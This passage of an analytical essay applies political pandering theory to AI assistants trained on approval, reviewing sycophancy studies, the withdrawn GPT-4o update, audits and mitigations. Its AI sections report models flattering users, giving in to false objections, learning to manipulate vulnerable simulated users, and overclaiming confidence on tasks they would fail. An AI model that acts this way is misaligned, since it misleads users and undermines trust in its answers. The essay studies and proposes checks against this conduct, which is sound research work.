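Their withdrawal removed a cheap way to send conflicting messages to different groups, but also many of the advertisements that a public repository would have exposed. Politicians can still post on the same platforms for free. If campaigns contradict themselves less in future advertisements, it will be hard to tell whether disclosure made them more honest or they moved the conflicting messages elsewhere.

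### Whether voters punish a change of position

Campaigns expect voters to care about inconsistency. The Los Angeles Times article *The Strategy Beneath the Flip-Flop Label* suggests that the charge of flip-flopping works because people treat inconsistency as evidence of bad character and already suspect that polling and spin have made politics phony.

Tomz and Van Houweling tested the charge by asking people to choose between two candidates. According to The Stanford Review's *A Guide to Flip-Flopping*, respondents read each candidate's past and present positions on abortion restrictions and on taxes for wealthy Americans. Either both candidates had been consistent, neither had, or only one had. When only one had, that candidate won by 57 percent to 43 on average. Van Houweling called this a cost of 14 points, which is the gap between the candidates. The candidate who had changed position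 fell seven points short of an even split.

Doherty, Dowling and Miller (2016), in *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?*, ran two experiments about a fictional state representative. In the first, all respondents read his positions on abortion, nuclear power and the retirement age, and some also read that he had switched sides on abortion, either the previous year or 20 years earlier. In the second, he had switched the previous year on one of four issues, or not at all. Respondents said how likely they would be to vote for him and rated his honesty and his ability to make tough decisions, among other things. Changing position often hurt him, but how much depended on the issue.

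Sarah Croco, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, comes close to saying the opposite. In Connecticut Public's *The political 'flip-flop' attack doesn't always pack a punch for voters* (2024), she says her survey experiments found "really no political cost at all" for a politician who switches to the position the respondent wants. People say such a politician has seen the light, but they call the same behaviour wishy-washy or unprincipled when the politician switches away from their position.

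These findings conflict less than they seem. Doherty and his co-authors also found that voters preferred a politician who had switched to their side to one who had always disagreed with them. The evidence was clear on abortion and on sending troops to fight Islamic State, borderline on nuclear power and weak on the retirement age. But a voter might prefer a convert to a consistent opponent and still like a consistent ally best.

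### The penalty for switching and the gain from agreeing

Suppose the councillor opposed the minimum-wage rise last year and supports it now. Say that agreeing with a voter adds 2 points to that voter's rating of her, disagreeing subtracts 2, and having switched subtracts 1 from every voter's rating. A shop worker who wants the rise rated her at −2 last year and rates her at +1 now. Her rating from a shop owner who opposes it has fallen from +2 to −3.

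She gains 3 points with each supporter of the rise and loses 5 with each opponent, so her average rating improves only if more than 62.5 percent of voters support the rise. If a fifth of voters don't care about the rise and only mark her down for switching, she needs the support of about 66 percent of the rest.

The numbers are invented, but Doherty and colleagues found the same pattern. They estimate that switching positions on abortion lowers a politician's rating by 0.229 units on their scale when the public is evenly divided. The gains and losses from agreement should roughly cancel in that case, so the drop reflects the penalty for switching. If 40 percent of people strongly supported the new position, 40 percent only somewhat opposed it and the rest were indifferent, the net loss would shrink to about zero. They conclude that a switch may hurt a politician overall unless a supermajority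 supports the new position.

Some of the penalty may have little to do with dishonesty. The Stanford Review also reports what Tomz and Van Houweling's respondents expected candidates to do in office. When a candidate had always wanted to raise taxes on the rich, 84 percent believed he would try. When he had switched from wanting to cut them, only 54 percent believed he would try to raise them, while 36 percent expected no change and 8 percent expected a cut. Counting a rise as 1, no change as 0 and a cut as −1, the average expectation was 0.46 for the convert and at least 0.68 for the consistent candidate. A voter who wants higher taxes on the rich could therefore prefer the consistent candidate without thinking the convert a worse person.

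Because of this discount, popular positions help candidates less when they adopt them late. Sixty-three percent of respondents wanted higher taxes on the rich and 7 percent wanted lower ones, but a candidate who abandoned tax cuts for tax rises gained only 15 percent in popularity against a rival who kept the old position. The researchers would have expected a much larger gain if voters looked only at current positions. Moving to the centre after a primary could even backfire, because the candidate lost the group he had abandoned and moderates rated him lower for moving.

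### Issues, time and explanations

Tomz and Van Houweling's respondents punished politicians more for changing position on taxes than on abortion, which surprised Van Houweling. Voters may also expect more loyalty to some positions than to others. *A question of commitment*, an experiment on political parties, found that people distinguish between a party's core and peripheral issues when they judge its commitment, whether or not they agree with the policy.

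*Flip-Flops and High Heels* (Croco and Gartner, 2014) reports a series of survey experiments in which people did not fault leaders for changing their minds about a war. They reacted to the leader's policy instead. Backing down from a threat may be different, because it can make a whole country look unreliable. In an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf found that Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for threatening another country and then backing down. Croco and two colleagues later argued, according to Maryland Today, that a presidential reversal no longer changes anyone's opinion because the country is so polarized. Their example was Trump's retreat from a decision to pull troops out of Syria. Voters' views of Trump may have hardened after the 2016 experiment, but the two claims also concern different kinds of reversal.

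In the Mark Jones experiment, switching positions on abortion 20 years ago did a politician less damage than switching last year. An old change looks less like a response to the coming election, and 20 years of sticking to the new position is fairly good evidence that he means it.

A good explanation can help even more. In *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning*, Robison (2016) had 1,550 American adults read about a candidate's position on the Dream Act, an immigration bill. Candidates who switched without explanation scored 0.30 standard deviations below consistent ones. The gap was 0.15 for candidates who justified the switch by appealing to fairness, but 0.26 for those who weighed the bill's good and bad effects.

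A second experiment, with 1,078 people, used a member of Congress and an obscure bill on patents. The comparison group heard nothing about the member's position on it. The other groups rated the member as follows:

| What people read about the member of Congress | Rating against the comparison group (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Accused of switching, but cleared by fact-checkers | −0.28 |
| Switched and gave no reason | −0.40 |
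| Switched and cited personal conscience | −0.15 |
| Switched and cited new information | −0.04 |

Members who said that new information had changed their minds suffered almost no penalty. Robison's results don't make clear why. Nobody learned which side of the patent bill the member had taken, so the explanation can't have worked by persuading people that the new position was right. It didn't make people think better of the member's motives either. In the first experiment, those who read an explanation put slightly more weight on motives such as winning votes.

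In the first row of the table, a false accusation did about 70 percent as much damage as a true one. This is worrying because an opponent can benefit from alleging a contradiction that doesn't exist. Gooch (2022), in *Candidate Repositioning, Valence, and a Backfire Effect from Criticism*, gave 2,694 people different accounts of a politician's policy on asylum seekers. Switching after the campaign made the politician less popular, but outside criticism of the switch could backfire. Robison's participants heard only the politician's explanation, whereas real voters would probably also hear a rival call it an excuse.

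### Two answers on the same afternoon

All of these experiments concern politicians who said one thing and later said another. Over a year, new evidence can change a person's mind. But the councillor has no such explanation, because on the same afternoon she tells the shop owner that she opposes the rise and the shop worker that she supports it.

Some of the findings probably still apply. If only 54 percent of people believe a candidate who changed sides some time ago, it is hard to see why more would believe one who holds both positions today. She should also gain less from agreeing with voters, because neither the owner nor the worker can tell which answer predicts her vote. Time and new information help a politician who has changed position, but she can't rely on either.

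But the penalty for a same-day contradiction may be smaller than we would predict by treating it as a change of position with no time elapsed. Partisans who hear a vague candidate tend to assume that she agrees with them, and they might do the same with a two-faced one. The worker could decide that the councillor had told him the truth and was humouring the owner. Croco's respondents forgave politicians who ended up on their side, and a contradiction lets both groups believe that the politician is on theirs.

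Some apparent contradictions also have an innocent explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *Beware the politician who won't flip-flop* recalls that critics attacked Barack Obama for repeatedly voting to fund the Iraq war while claiming unwavering opposition to it. A senator can oppose a war and still think soldiers already fighting it need equipment. The owner and the worker would need to see the councillor's full answers to be sure she had contradicted herself.

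Researchers could measure the difference by describing Mark Jones in two ways. One group would read that he supported a later retirement age last year and opposes it now. Another would read that he told one audience he supported it and another that he opposed it, in the same week. Both groups would then learn that he voted against it, so any difference in his ratings could come only from how he had contradicted himself. Researchers should also ask participants which of his statements they had believed, to find out how many assumed he was lying to someone else.

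### Whether punishing inconsistency stops politicians learning

A politician has little use for evidence if changing her mind would hurt her too much. *Consistency versus Responsiveness* describes how legislators are supposed to adjust when conditions or their constituents' attitudes change, but risk being called flip-floppers if they do. Van Houweling thought this penalty would make compromise on health care harder for Republicans who had already rejected reform in public. The penalty may also affect the positions politicians take initially. In the model in *Strategic Flip-Flopping in Political Competition*, candidates start further from the centre when the penalty for moving later is large enough, because they hope public opinion will turn out to favour them and they won't have to move.

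The penalty is also poorly targeted. The councillor can gain support overall by abandoning a sound policy because most of the town dislikes it, but if she adopts an unpopular policy after reading new research, she loses support for both the disagreement and the switch. Voters who react this way tolerate pandering and punish the kind of learning they most need from an official who knows more than they do.

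Meijers and Dassonneville (2026), in *Who accepts party policy change?*, surveyed more than 12,000 people in Germany, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Britain, and found that a slight majority thought parties should be able to change their positions. Supporters of change tended to mention the need to adapt, while opponents mentioned opportunism. People with populist attitudes were much less accepting. Voters are less forgiving when a particular party changes its position, though. In a 2022 experiment in Germany, they generally rated a party lower if it reversed its policy on nuclear power or on vaccinating children against Covid-19, even when they read that new scientific evidence was the reason.

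Voters have good reason to impose some penalty, because they would learn very little from a campaign promise if politicians could change position without one. They also can't forgive everyone who mentions new information, because a panderer can mention it too. Robison's member of Congress recovered nearly all the lost support by citing new information. Voters would do better to ask what the information was, when the politician got it and whether it bears on the decision. The councillor could meet this standard by publishing her figures on job losses when she announces her change of mind.

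Same-day contradictions don't raise this problem. The councillor learned nothing about the minimum wage between seeing the owner and seeing the worker, so voters can punish her for contradicting herself without discouraging her from learning.

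## What pandering theory predicts for models trained on approval

Because an AI assistant doesn't run for office, the theory of pandering applies to it only if something in its training serves the same function as an election.

In training on approval, the rater corresponds most closely to the voter, and the reward to re-election. In the model by Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts, an incumbent's temptation to pander depends on q, the probability that voters learn before the election whether a policy was right. The equivalent of q in training is the probability that a rater can tell which answer is right before choosing one.

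Suppose the shop owner says something false about the minimum wage, and a rater compares an answer that agrees with her and one that corrects her. If he can check, he picks the correction. If he can't, he picks the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time. The correction then wins with probability

q + 0.4(1 − q)

This is more than one half whenever q is above one sixth. The threshold rises to 0.375 if raters who can't check choose agreement 80 percent of the time. If they always choose it, the threshold is one half, the same as for an incumbent who knew that the unpopular policy was right. When raters only mildly prefer agreement, a little checking is enough to make training favour correction.

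This mapping leads to four predictions:

1. Models should tailor their answers most on questions that raters find hardest to check.
2. They should tailor little on settled facts.
3. They should tailor more when the conversation reveals what the user thinks.
4. Telling different users opposite things should cost a model nothing, because raters normally compare several answers to one prompt and don't see what the model told anyone else.

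### Whether approval teaches agreement

The predictions assume that models learn to agree with users from people's ratings of their answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), an important source for that idea, used preference data from Anthropic to estimate which features of an answer made people prefer it. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, although the preference model also rewarded truthful answers.

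*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of preference data and found a less consistent pattern. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate, and rewarding agreement with a user who is right does not teach a model to pander.

Neither study shows at which stage of training a model learns to agree. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers released a version from each stage. After training on example answers but before any preference-based training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were after preference-based training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

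Some changes were larger than the average. In the test most like political pandering, users described their beliefs and asked for the model's opinion. One of the models, Tülu 3, sided with them 72 percent of the time at the start, 85 percent after training on the example answers and 92 percent after the preference stage. Yang and colleagues also point out that other AI models, which had gone through preference-based training, wrote much of the example data. Human approval may therefore have influenced the open models indirectly, through that data.

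A single sycophancy score can also mix different behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, note that a model changes its answer only if a user's claim outweighs its initial preference for that answer. If the model favours the right answer by odds of seven to one, a claim that shifts the odds fivefold won't change its answer, but one that shifts them tenfold will. Two models can therefore give a user's claim the same weight and still change their answers at different rates, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed.

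Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included someone's claim about the answer, even models that had only learned to predict text gave it some weight, and gave a professor more weight than an unreliable source. But when a user objected to their answer without giving a reason or an alternative, these models mostly kept it. Every version with later training dropped its answer more often. Deference to a source therefore seems to come from human writing, and giving way to an objection from later training.

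The clearest causal evidence comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked OLMo 3, which Yang and colleagues also studied, questions it could answer correctly and then had a user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time before the preference stage and 32 percent afterwards.

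No human raters judged the answers in that stage. For about half the pairs, the developers labelled a large model's answer as better and a small model's as worse. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to users. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35 percent of the time, and swapping the labels lowered the rate to 0.6 percent. Only 11 of the dataset's 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in.

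Preference-based training can therefore make a model more agreeable even if nobody rewards agreement. This is strong evidence about the training method but not about approval, because OLMo 3 picked up a habit of the model whose answers the developers labelled as better. The size of the effect also depends on the test. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only about 3 points for OLMo 3 at the same stage, but they used different questions, and their rebuttals included reasons and citations. Approval is probably one of several sources of agreement, and we can't tell from these small models how much it contributes in the largest assistants.

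### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward for user approval, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions.

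OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. By 27 April the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's system prompt that night. It began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

The trial before release was like an election held before a policy's results are known, because a user can tell at once whether an answer feels supportive but may need weeks to find out that the advice was bad. OpenAI relied on the trial users' approval, and its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

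This is suggestive evidence that approval causes agreement, but the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account doesn't include results for a version with only the new reward.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a user who states a mistaken belief in the prompt naturally holds the same belief when rating. An independent rater might recognize the mistake. Thumbs-up data from ChatGPT might therefore be riskier than independent ratings, since users are rating answers to their own prompts.

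### When a judge compares two chatbots

In theory, a judge can compare answers without rewarding agreement. Hörner and Onuchic model a judge choosing between an informed chatbot and an uninformed one, each aiming only to be chosen.

Suppose the question is how much employment in a town's shops changed after an earlier minimum-wage rise, and every figure from −10 to +10 percent is equally likely. One chatbot has the data and the other has to make up a figure. The judge doesn't know which is which, but she has a rough estimate that is never more than 5 percentage points off, so she can rule out any figure further from it than that. The true figure always passes this check. If the made-up figure fails, she knows which chatbot has the data. If both pass, the evidence gives her no reason to prefer either.

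How she breaks those ties determines whether pandering helps the chatbot. A made-up figure of 0 passes half the time, while +10 passes only a quarter of the time, because her estimate is more often near the middle. If she tossed a coin in a tie, the uninformed chatbot would do best by saying 0, the figure she is most likely to find plausible. Ottaviani and Sørensen found the same bias toward the expected answer in their model of a single expert.

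Hörner and Onuchic show that the judge can remove this advantage by favouring the less expected figure. In this example, she would choose a made-up 0 in 42 percent of ties and a made-up +10 in 83 percent. Each would then win about 21 percent of the time overall, so the uninformed chatbot would gain nothing by guessing the more expected figures and could spread its guesses over the whole range. The informed chatbot would do best by telling the truth, because a false figure might fail the check. The judge would pick the informed chatbot 79 percent of the time, and no other procedure, including a longer debate, could do better.

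The judge loses nothing by favouring the less expected figure, since she is undecided anyway. But she doesn't have to favour it, and the model also has an equilibrium in which the answers are uninformative and she picks at random. Real raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's views, so they may well favour the more expected figure instead, and a judge who breaks ties that way rewards pandering again.

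The uninformed chatbot can pander even when the judge uses the best rule. If true figures cluster closely enough around the middle, it stops giving extreme ones. It also avoids extreme figures if she trusts it more than its rival from the start. If she thinks it is twice as likely as its rival to be informed, it guesses only between −5 and +5, whereas an uninformed chatbot that she trusts less still uses the whole range. A well-known assistant's invented answers might therefore be more conventional than an unfamiliar one's, and harder to catch.

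In the basic model, made-up answers win more often when they are harder to check, but they don't become more agreeable, so the model doesn't support the prediction that difficulty in checking increases pandering. If the judge's estimate could be off by 10 points instead of 5, the uninformed chatbot would win 33 percent of the time instead of 21, but it would still spread its guesses evenly.

The result applies only to facts, because it needs a true answer that one chatbot knows and the judge knows something about. It covers the effect of a past wage rise on jobs, but not whether higher pay is worth some lost hours, because no data could make a chatbot the expert on that question and the judge can't use their values to detect a bluff. Even for facts, the weaker chatbot must have no independent information that the stronger one lacks, though both can be imperfectly informed. The theoretical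 model therefore fits a choice between rival products better than it fits most training, in which raters often compare answers from one AI model with the same information.

### Where the comparison with elections fails

Voters live under the policies they choose, while a paid rater judges answers to other people's questions and rarely learns how those answers worked out. A politician who can't run again has no votes to gain by pandering, but a model's learned habits persist after the ratings stop.

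Pandering also requires an official to act against what she believes. For factual questions, researchers can reasonably use the answer a model gives before anyone objects as a substitute for its belief. Blank and colleagues did this when they counted only questions the model had first answered correctly. A model's view on abortion has no comparable substitute, because no answer is known to be correct and the model's answer to an anonymous user may already be tailored.

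A model may also tailor its answers because it learned from text by people who tailor theirs. The models that gave more weight to a professor had not yet been trained on approval, but their training text included many examples of people deferring to professors. Developers then add their own rules, so an assistant that refuses to discuss abortion may be following a company policy that raters did not choose.

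The theory also assumes that officials calculate what will keep them in office. Language models don't reliably make this kind of calculation, even when researchers tell them the payoffs. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that each saw a number between 0 and 1 and then advised a listener. Each model's payoff was highest if the listener acted on a number slightly above the one the model saw, and this gap was the model's bias. In theory, such an adviser should reveal only a rough range, but the models mostly reported the true number plus their bias. With a bias of 0.12, a model that saw 0.40 would typically report 0.52, which a listener who knew the bias could easily correct. Telling the models to maximize their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

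Exaggeration does more harm when the listener can't correct for it. In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), an AI agent earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, and the user learns whether the agent can do the task only by handing it over. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in this game. A language model playing the agent was told which tasks it would probably fail, and it claimed high confidence on 56 percent of them. It could report only high or low confidence, so the user couldn't correct for the exaggeration. Both experiments put the incentives in the prompt, so they can't show what training on approval would teach.

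### How the predictions fare

The best-supported prediction is that models tailor more when they know what the user thinks. In the audits by Törnberg and Schimmel, all six models moved toward a user who declared a party. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found something similar when they trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. But this evidence does little to show that approval is the cause. A model can't deliberately agree with a view it knows nothing about, so we would expect the same pattern if models tailored their answers because they imitate human writing.

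The prediction about settled facts holds for well-known facts but not for facts in general. Five of the six systems that Timoneda tested kept the same position on climate change regardless of who was asking, whereas OLMo 3 dropped about a third of its correct answers to exam-style questions under pressure. Pandering theory can explain both results, because a rater probably knows that humans are warming the climate but may not know the answer to a specialist exam question.

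Another possible explanation is the model's confidence, since preference-based training adds little agreement where the starting model is already sure of its answer. But Yao and colleagues found that when an objection named an alternative answer, most models with later training gave up answers they were confident in nearly as readily as answers they were unsure of, which counts against relying on confidence.

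Researchers have not directly tested whether models tailor their answers most where raters find answers hardest to check. Raters can't mark a view on pizza or abortion as right or wrong, yet all the systems Timoneda tested followed the user on pizza, while most usually refused to answer on abortion. Timoneda's explanation is that a partisan answer on abortion, unlike an answer about pizza, can embarrass the developer. If so, the systems should also hold firm on climate change.

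An experiment could separate the two explanations by training two copies of a model on the same questions and under the same developer's rules. The people rating the first copy's answers would have a reliable answer key, and those rating the second copy's would not. If the second copy agreed with mistaken users more often, the difficulty of checking answers would be the cause.

The remaining prediction is that a model is not penalized for contradicting itself across users, which is true of the usual rating procedure. Whether this leads to more tailoring is less certain, because no study has compared models trained with and without such a penalty. Timoneda argues that developers' rules restrain what a system says and how often it refuses much more than which users it refuses, because people can notice and quote the first two. Claude's answers on abortion fit this argument, because a liberal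 who got a refusal could not have known that some strong conservatives got an answer.

The GPT-4o update also fits the theory. Its flattery was obvious within a single conversation, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. If the model had instead calmly told the shop owner that the rise was a mistake and the shop worker that it was overdue, neither would have had much reason to complain.

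## Which checks on pandering could work for AI systems

A third party has to compare the answers that an assistant gives privately to a shop owner and a shop worker. Rivals and reporters do this with politicians by comparing their speeches to different audiences. An auditor can pose as both users and compare the assistant's answers without waiting for a leak.

### Paired audits by outsiders

A minimal paired audit could work like this:

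1. Choose a contested question, a settled one and a matter of taste, and fix the wording of each.
2. Write scripts for two users who differ only in the politics they reveal, and for a third who reveals nothing.
3. Hold at least 50 separate conversations per user on each question, with memory switched off.
4. Hide the user's side of the conversation from the graders, who score each answer on a fixed scale and count refusals separately.
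5. Compare the two users' average scores, and the share of conversations in which each got an answer.
6. Save the conversations, and repeat the audit whenever the developer releases a new version.

The uncertainty depends on how much the answers to each user vary:

shift = average for user A − average for user B

standard error = √(s_A² / n_A + s_B² / n_B)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores for one user, and n is the number of conversations. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the shift to 1.96 above it.

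Timoneda held 50 conversations about abortion with GPT-5.5 for each kind of user. The answers averaged 8.40 for strong liberals and 4.82 for strong conservatives, a shift of 3.58 points. The answers to strong conservatives fell on both sides of the issue and in the middle, so suppose their standard deviation was 2.5, compared with 1 for the answers to strong liberals. The standard error of the shift would then be 0.38 and the 95% interval would run from about 2.8 to 4.3, so chance couldn't explain the shift.

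Each conversation contained three scored answers, but an auditor should count conversations rather than answers, because answers within a conversation resemble each other. Treating all 150 answers as independent would shrink the margin of error from 0.75 to 0.43 and make the audit look more precise than it is. An auditor who tests 20 questions should also expect about one to show a shift outside the margin even if the model treats everyone alike.

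Audits need repeating because versions of the same model can differ. When strongly liberal users pressed the model twice, Grok 3's answers averaged 9.2 and Grok 4.3's averaged 3.9. Nobody can query Grok 3 any longer, so Timoneda could compare the two only because the earlier conversations had been saved.

An audit can test a different version of a system from the one most people use. Timoneda reached the three closed systems through their programming interfaces, whereas most people use an app that adds the developer's standing instructions, called a system prompt. Auditors therefore need access to the public version. A developer could also train a model on an auditor's published scripts, so some scripts should stay private. A model that never changed its answers would pass the audit, so the auditor should add conversations in which the user supplies strong new evidence and check that the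 answer changes.

Automatic graders make mistakes too. Timoneda's two AI judges agreed in 93.9 percent of cases, but only 78 percent of answers were within one point of human scores in a check. Such errors matter little for a shift of 3.58 points, but they could create or hide a half-point shift if the graders err in one direction for one kind of user.

Exposing a politician's inconsistency restrains the politician only if somebody punishes it, and many voters forgive a politician who ends up on their side. Users may be just as forgiving of an assistant that agrees with them. Journalists and large customers seem more likely than users to act on an audit that finds inconsistent answers.

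### What developers have tested

The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 mostly vary a question's political slant rather than who is asking it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One version of the border question refers to "racist border militarization" and another to an invasion. GPT-5 then graded the answers for five faults, including one-sided coverage and language that amplifies the user's slant.

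A loaded question reveals something about the user, so this test can catch some tailoring, but it can't replace a test of how models respond to a user's stated identity. The two border questions differ in content as well as in politics, and the grader scores each answer separately. Strongly liberal wording pulled the models furthest from objectivity, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel found that models moved much further for a declared conservative.

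OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, up to 1 percent of political answers could still show signs of bias.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing perspectives, such as essays for and against a policy. A Claude model judged whether the two responses in each pair were equally helpful and well argued. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent, GPT-5 89 percent and Llama 4 66 percent. This is a good test of whether an assistant will help both sides write a speech. But a model could score perfectly by giving a business owner an excellent case against a wage rise and a worker an equally good case for it, even if each had asked for the model's honest opinion.

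The choice of grader also affects the results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses even-handed even though one of them sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

Anthropic continues to repeat its test. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent for even-handedness, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5, and that refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. The improvement came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. The test still uses opposing requests and does not put the same question to users with different politics. The safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers subjects such as mental health and teenage users but includes no test of political bias.

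### What the law requires

Current rules mostly address what a system says or how its developer manages risks. Timoneda notes that China requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values", while the EU's AI Act gives general-purpose models duties on transparency and systemic risk. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order aims to keep "woke" AI out of government. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), it was still unclear in October how companies could comply. None of these measures appears to require developers to report how a system's answers vary from user to user.

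A disclosure rule for AI systems could follow the European rule on political advertising, which makes advertisers disclose whether they targeted particular groups. Timoneda suggests that the documentation published with each model should report the share of users who get an answer, how that share and the model's position change with the user's politics, and what its refusals convey. Regulators could require those figures without deciding which answer about abortion is neutral, which few people would trust a government to decide.

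A model that gave everyone the same slanted answer would score very well on these figures. Developers might also withdraw from the subject altogether, as Google and Meta did in response to the advertising rules.

### Answering as if both sides were reading

A candidate whose speeches appear in newspapers everywhere needs words that he can defend to all his voters. A developer could imitate this by telling an assistant that a shop owner and a shop worker will both read its answer. It could also build the idea into training by having raters from both sides score every answer and rewarding the lower of the two scores. With invented scores out of 10, that might look like this:

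| Answer | Rater who favours owners | Rater who favours workers | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rise is a mistake | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| The evidence is mixed, but the rise is worth having | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Fair pay and healthy businesses both matter | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Using the lower of the two readers' scores removes the reward for a one-sided answer, but it favours an answer that tells neither reader anything. Publicity can have a similar effect on people. Newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee, for example, dissented less once they knew others would read their words. Raters would therefore also have to check whether each answer includes the main facts and addresses the question.

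There is only indirect evidence that any of these checks work. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude on traits that include answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, but it hasn't published a comparison with a model trained without that trait. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, who found that a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral and that more users trusted those answers. Greater trust doesn't show that the owner and the worker would get the same answer.

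Giving a model both sides' arguments is not enough to stop it pandering. For *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about cleaning up after meals. Each prompt contained both people's full accounts, labelled "my side" and "their side", and the model had to say whom it sided with. The researchers then swapped the labels. A model that judged only the content would favour the same person both times.

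GPT-4.1 shifted toward whichever person was the user by an average of 9.34 in log-odds, enough to raise the probability of siding with that person from 1 percent to 99 percent. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, favoured the user in all 60 disputes.

However, nobody told the models that the other flatmate would read the verdict. Adding that sentence to the prompt would be an easy way to test the effect of a joint audience. A general instruction about the model's own politics seems less promising, because Fu and colleagues found that giving models a political persona mainly changed their starting position and did little to reduce the influence of the user's identity or opinion.

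### Hiding the user from the model

A model can't tailor its answer to a user's politics if it has no way of telling what they are, just as speakers can't adapt to an eavesdropper they don't know about. It is much harder to make a model disregard what it has already read. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and favoured the other person in the user's dispute. In a related experiment on decisions such as loans and promotions, they asked it to estimate what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender. This more than doubled the gap between its answers and those it gave when it really didn't know.

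Models have difficulty ignoring information they have already seen, as people do in research on hindsight. But a model can query a copy of itself that has never seen the information, which Christian and Mazor call self-blinding. For disputes between the user and another person, they replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q", got a verdict from the blinded copy, and showed that verdict to the original model before it answered.

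GPT-4.1 followed the blinded verdict 79 percent of the time, and its bias toward the user became much smaller. It followed the verdict more often when the verdict favoured the user (83 percent) than when it didn't (76 percent). Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic". The evidence for "knowingly" is thin, because the words "my side" were still in the prompt and could have influenced the answer even with the blinded verdict present. The developer could avoid the problem by sending the user the blinded verdict directly.

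But someone or something has to remove the right information first. In the disputes, the models seldom consulted a blinded copy on their own, and when they did, they often left out facts the copy needed. In the race and gender experiment, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 18 to 33 percent of the requests it wrote, depending on its instructions.

Signs of a user's politics would be harder to remove than a pronoun. Deleting "as a conservative" leaves the user's stated opinions in place, and even a phrase such as "illegal immigrants" can reveal their politics. Blinding also doesn't correct a model's usual political lean.

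Hiding the owner's details from the assistant would also make its advice less useful to her. If she asks how to prepare for the rise, the assistant needs to know that she owns a shop, how many people work there and how thin her margins are. It could also guess her politics from those facts. A blinded copy could answer what the rise would do to the town, and the original model could then apply that answer to her accounts without changing it. This division would fail where the right recommendation depends on who is asking, and Christian and Mazor accept that fairness sometimes requires knowing a fact about someone. Their method also makes answers slower and more expensive, and they tested it on two models that are now old.

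### Keeping approval out of the reward

Judges can make unpopular decisions because voters can't remove them. The equivalent in training is to reward answers to contested political questions for how closely they match a written standard, instead of for user approval or raters' preferences. Anthropic does something similar in its character training, which rewards answers that are closer to a list of traits, but it has not reported how much this reduces tailoring. Claude tends to answer questions about abortion from strong conservatives and almost nobody else, which suggests that a written commitment to fairness doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

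Insulating only the political questions might also fail, because agreeableness can spread from unrelated training data, as it did in the experiment by Blank and colleagues. A developer would also have to check whether its ordinary training examples make the model more agreeable.

The written standard can itself encourage pandering. In one of the traits it lists for Claude, Anthropic writes that it is not Claude's place "to push humans to challenge their perspectives", and that Claude should present objective data instead. That is sensible when the owner and the worker disagree about what matters. But if the owner has misread the employment figures, an assistant that follows this guidance closely might show her the right figures without telling her she is wrong.

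Insulation would also make the developer even less accountable to users. A thumbs-down is one of the few ways they can object to how an assistant treats them, and it would no longer affect the reward. The company would still be open to pressure from others, including a government that buys its products. Maskin and Tirole argued that unelected officials should have narrower powers than elected ones, and a developer could apply the same principle by insulating only the topics on a published list. It could also publish the standard and have staff read complaints without feeding them into the reward.

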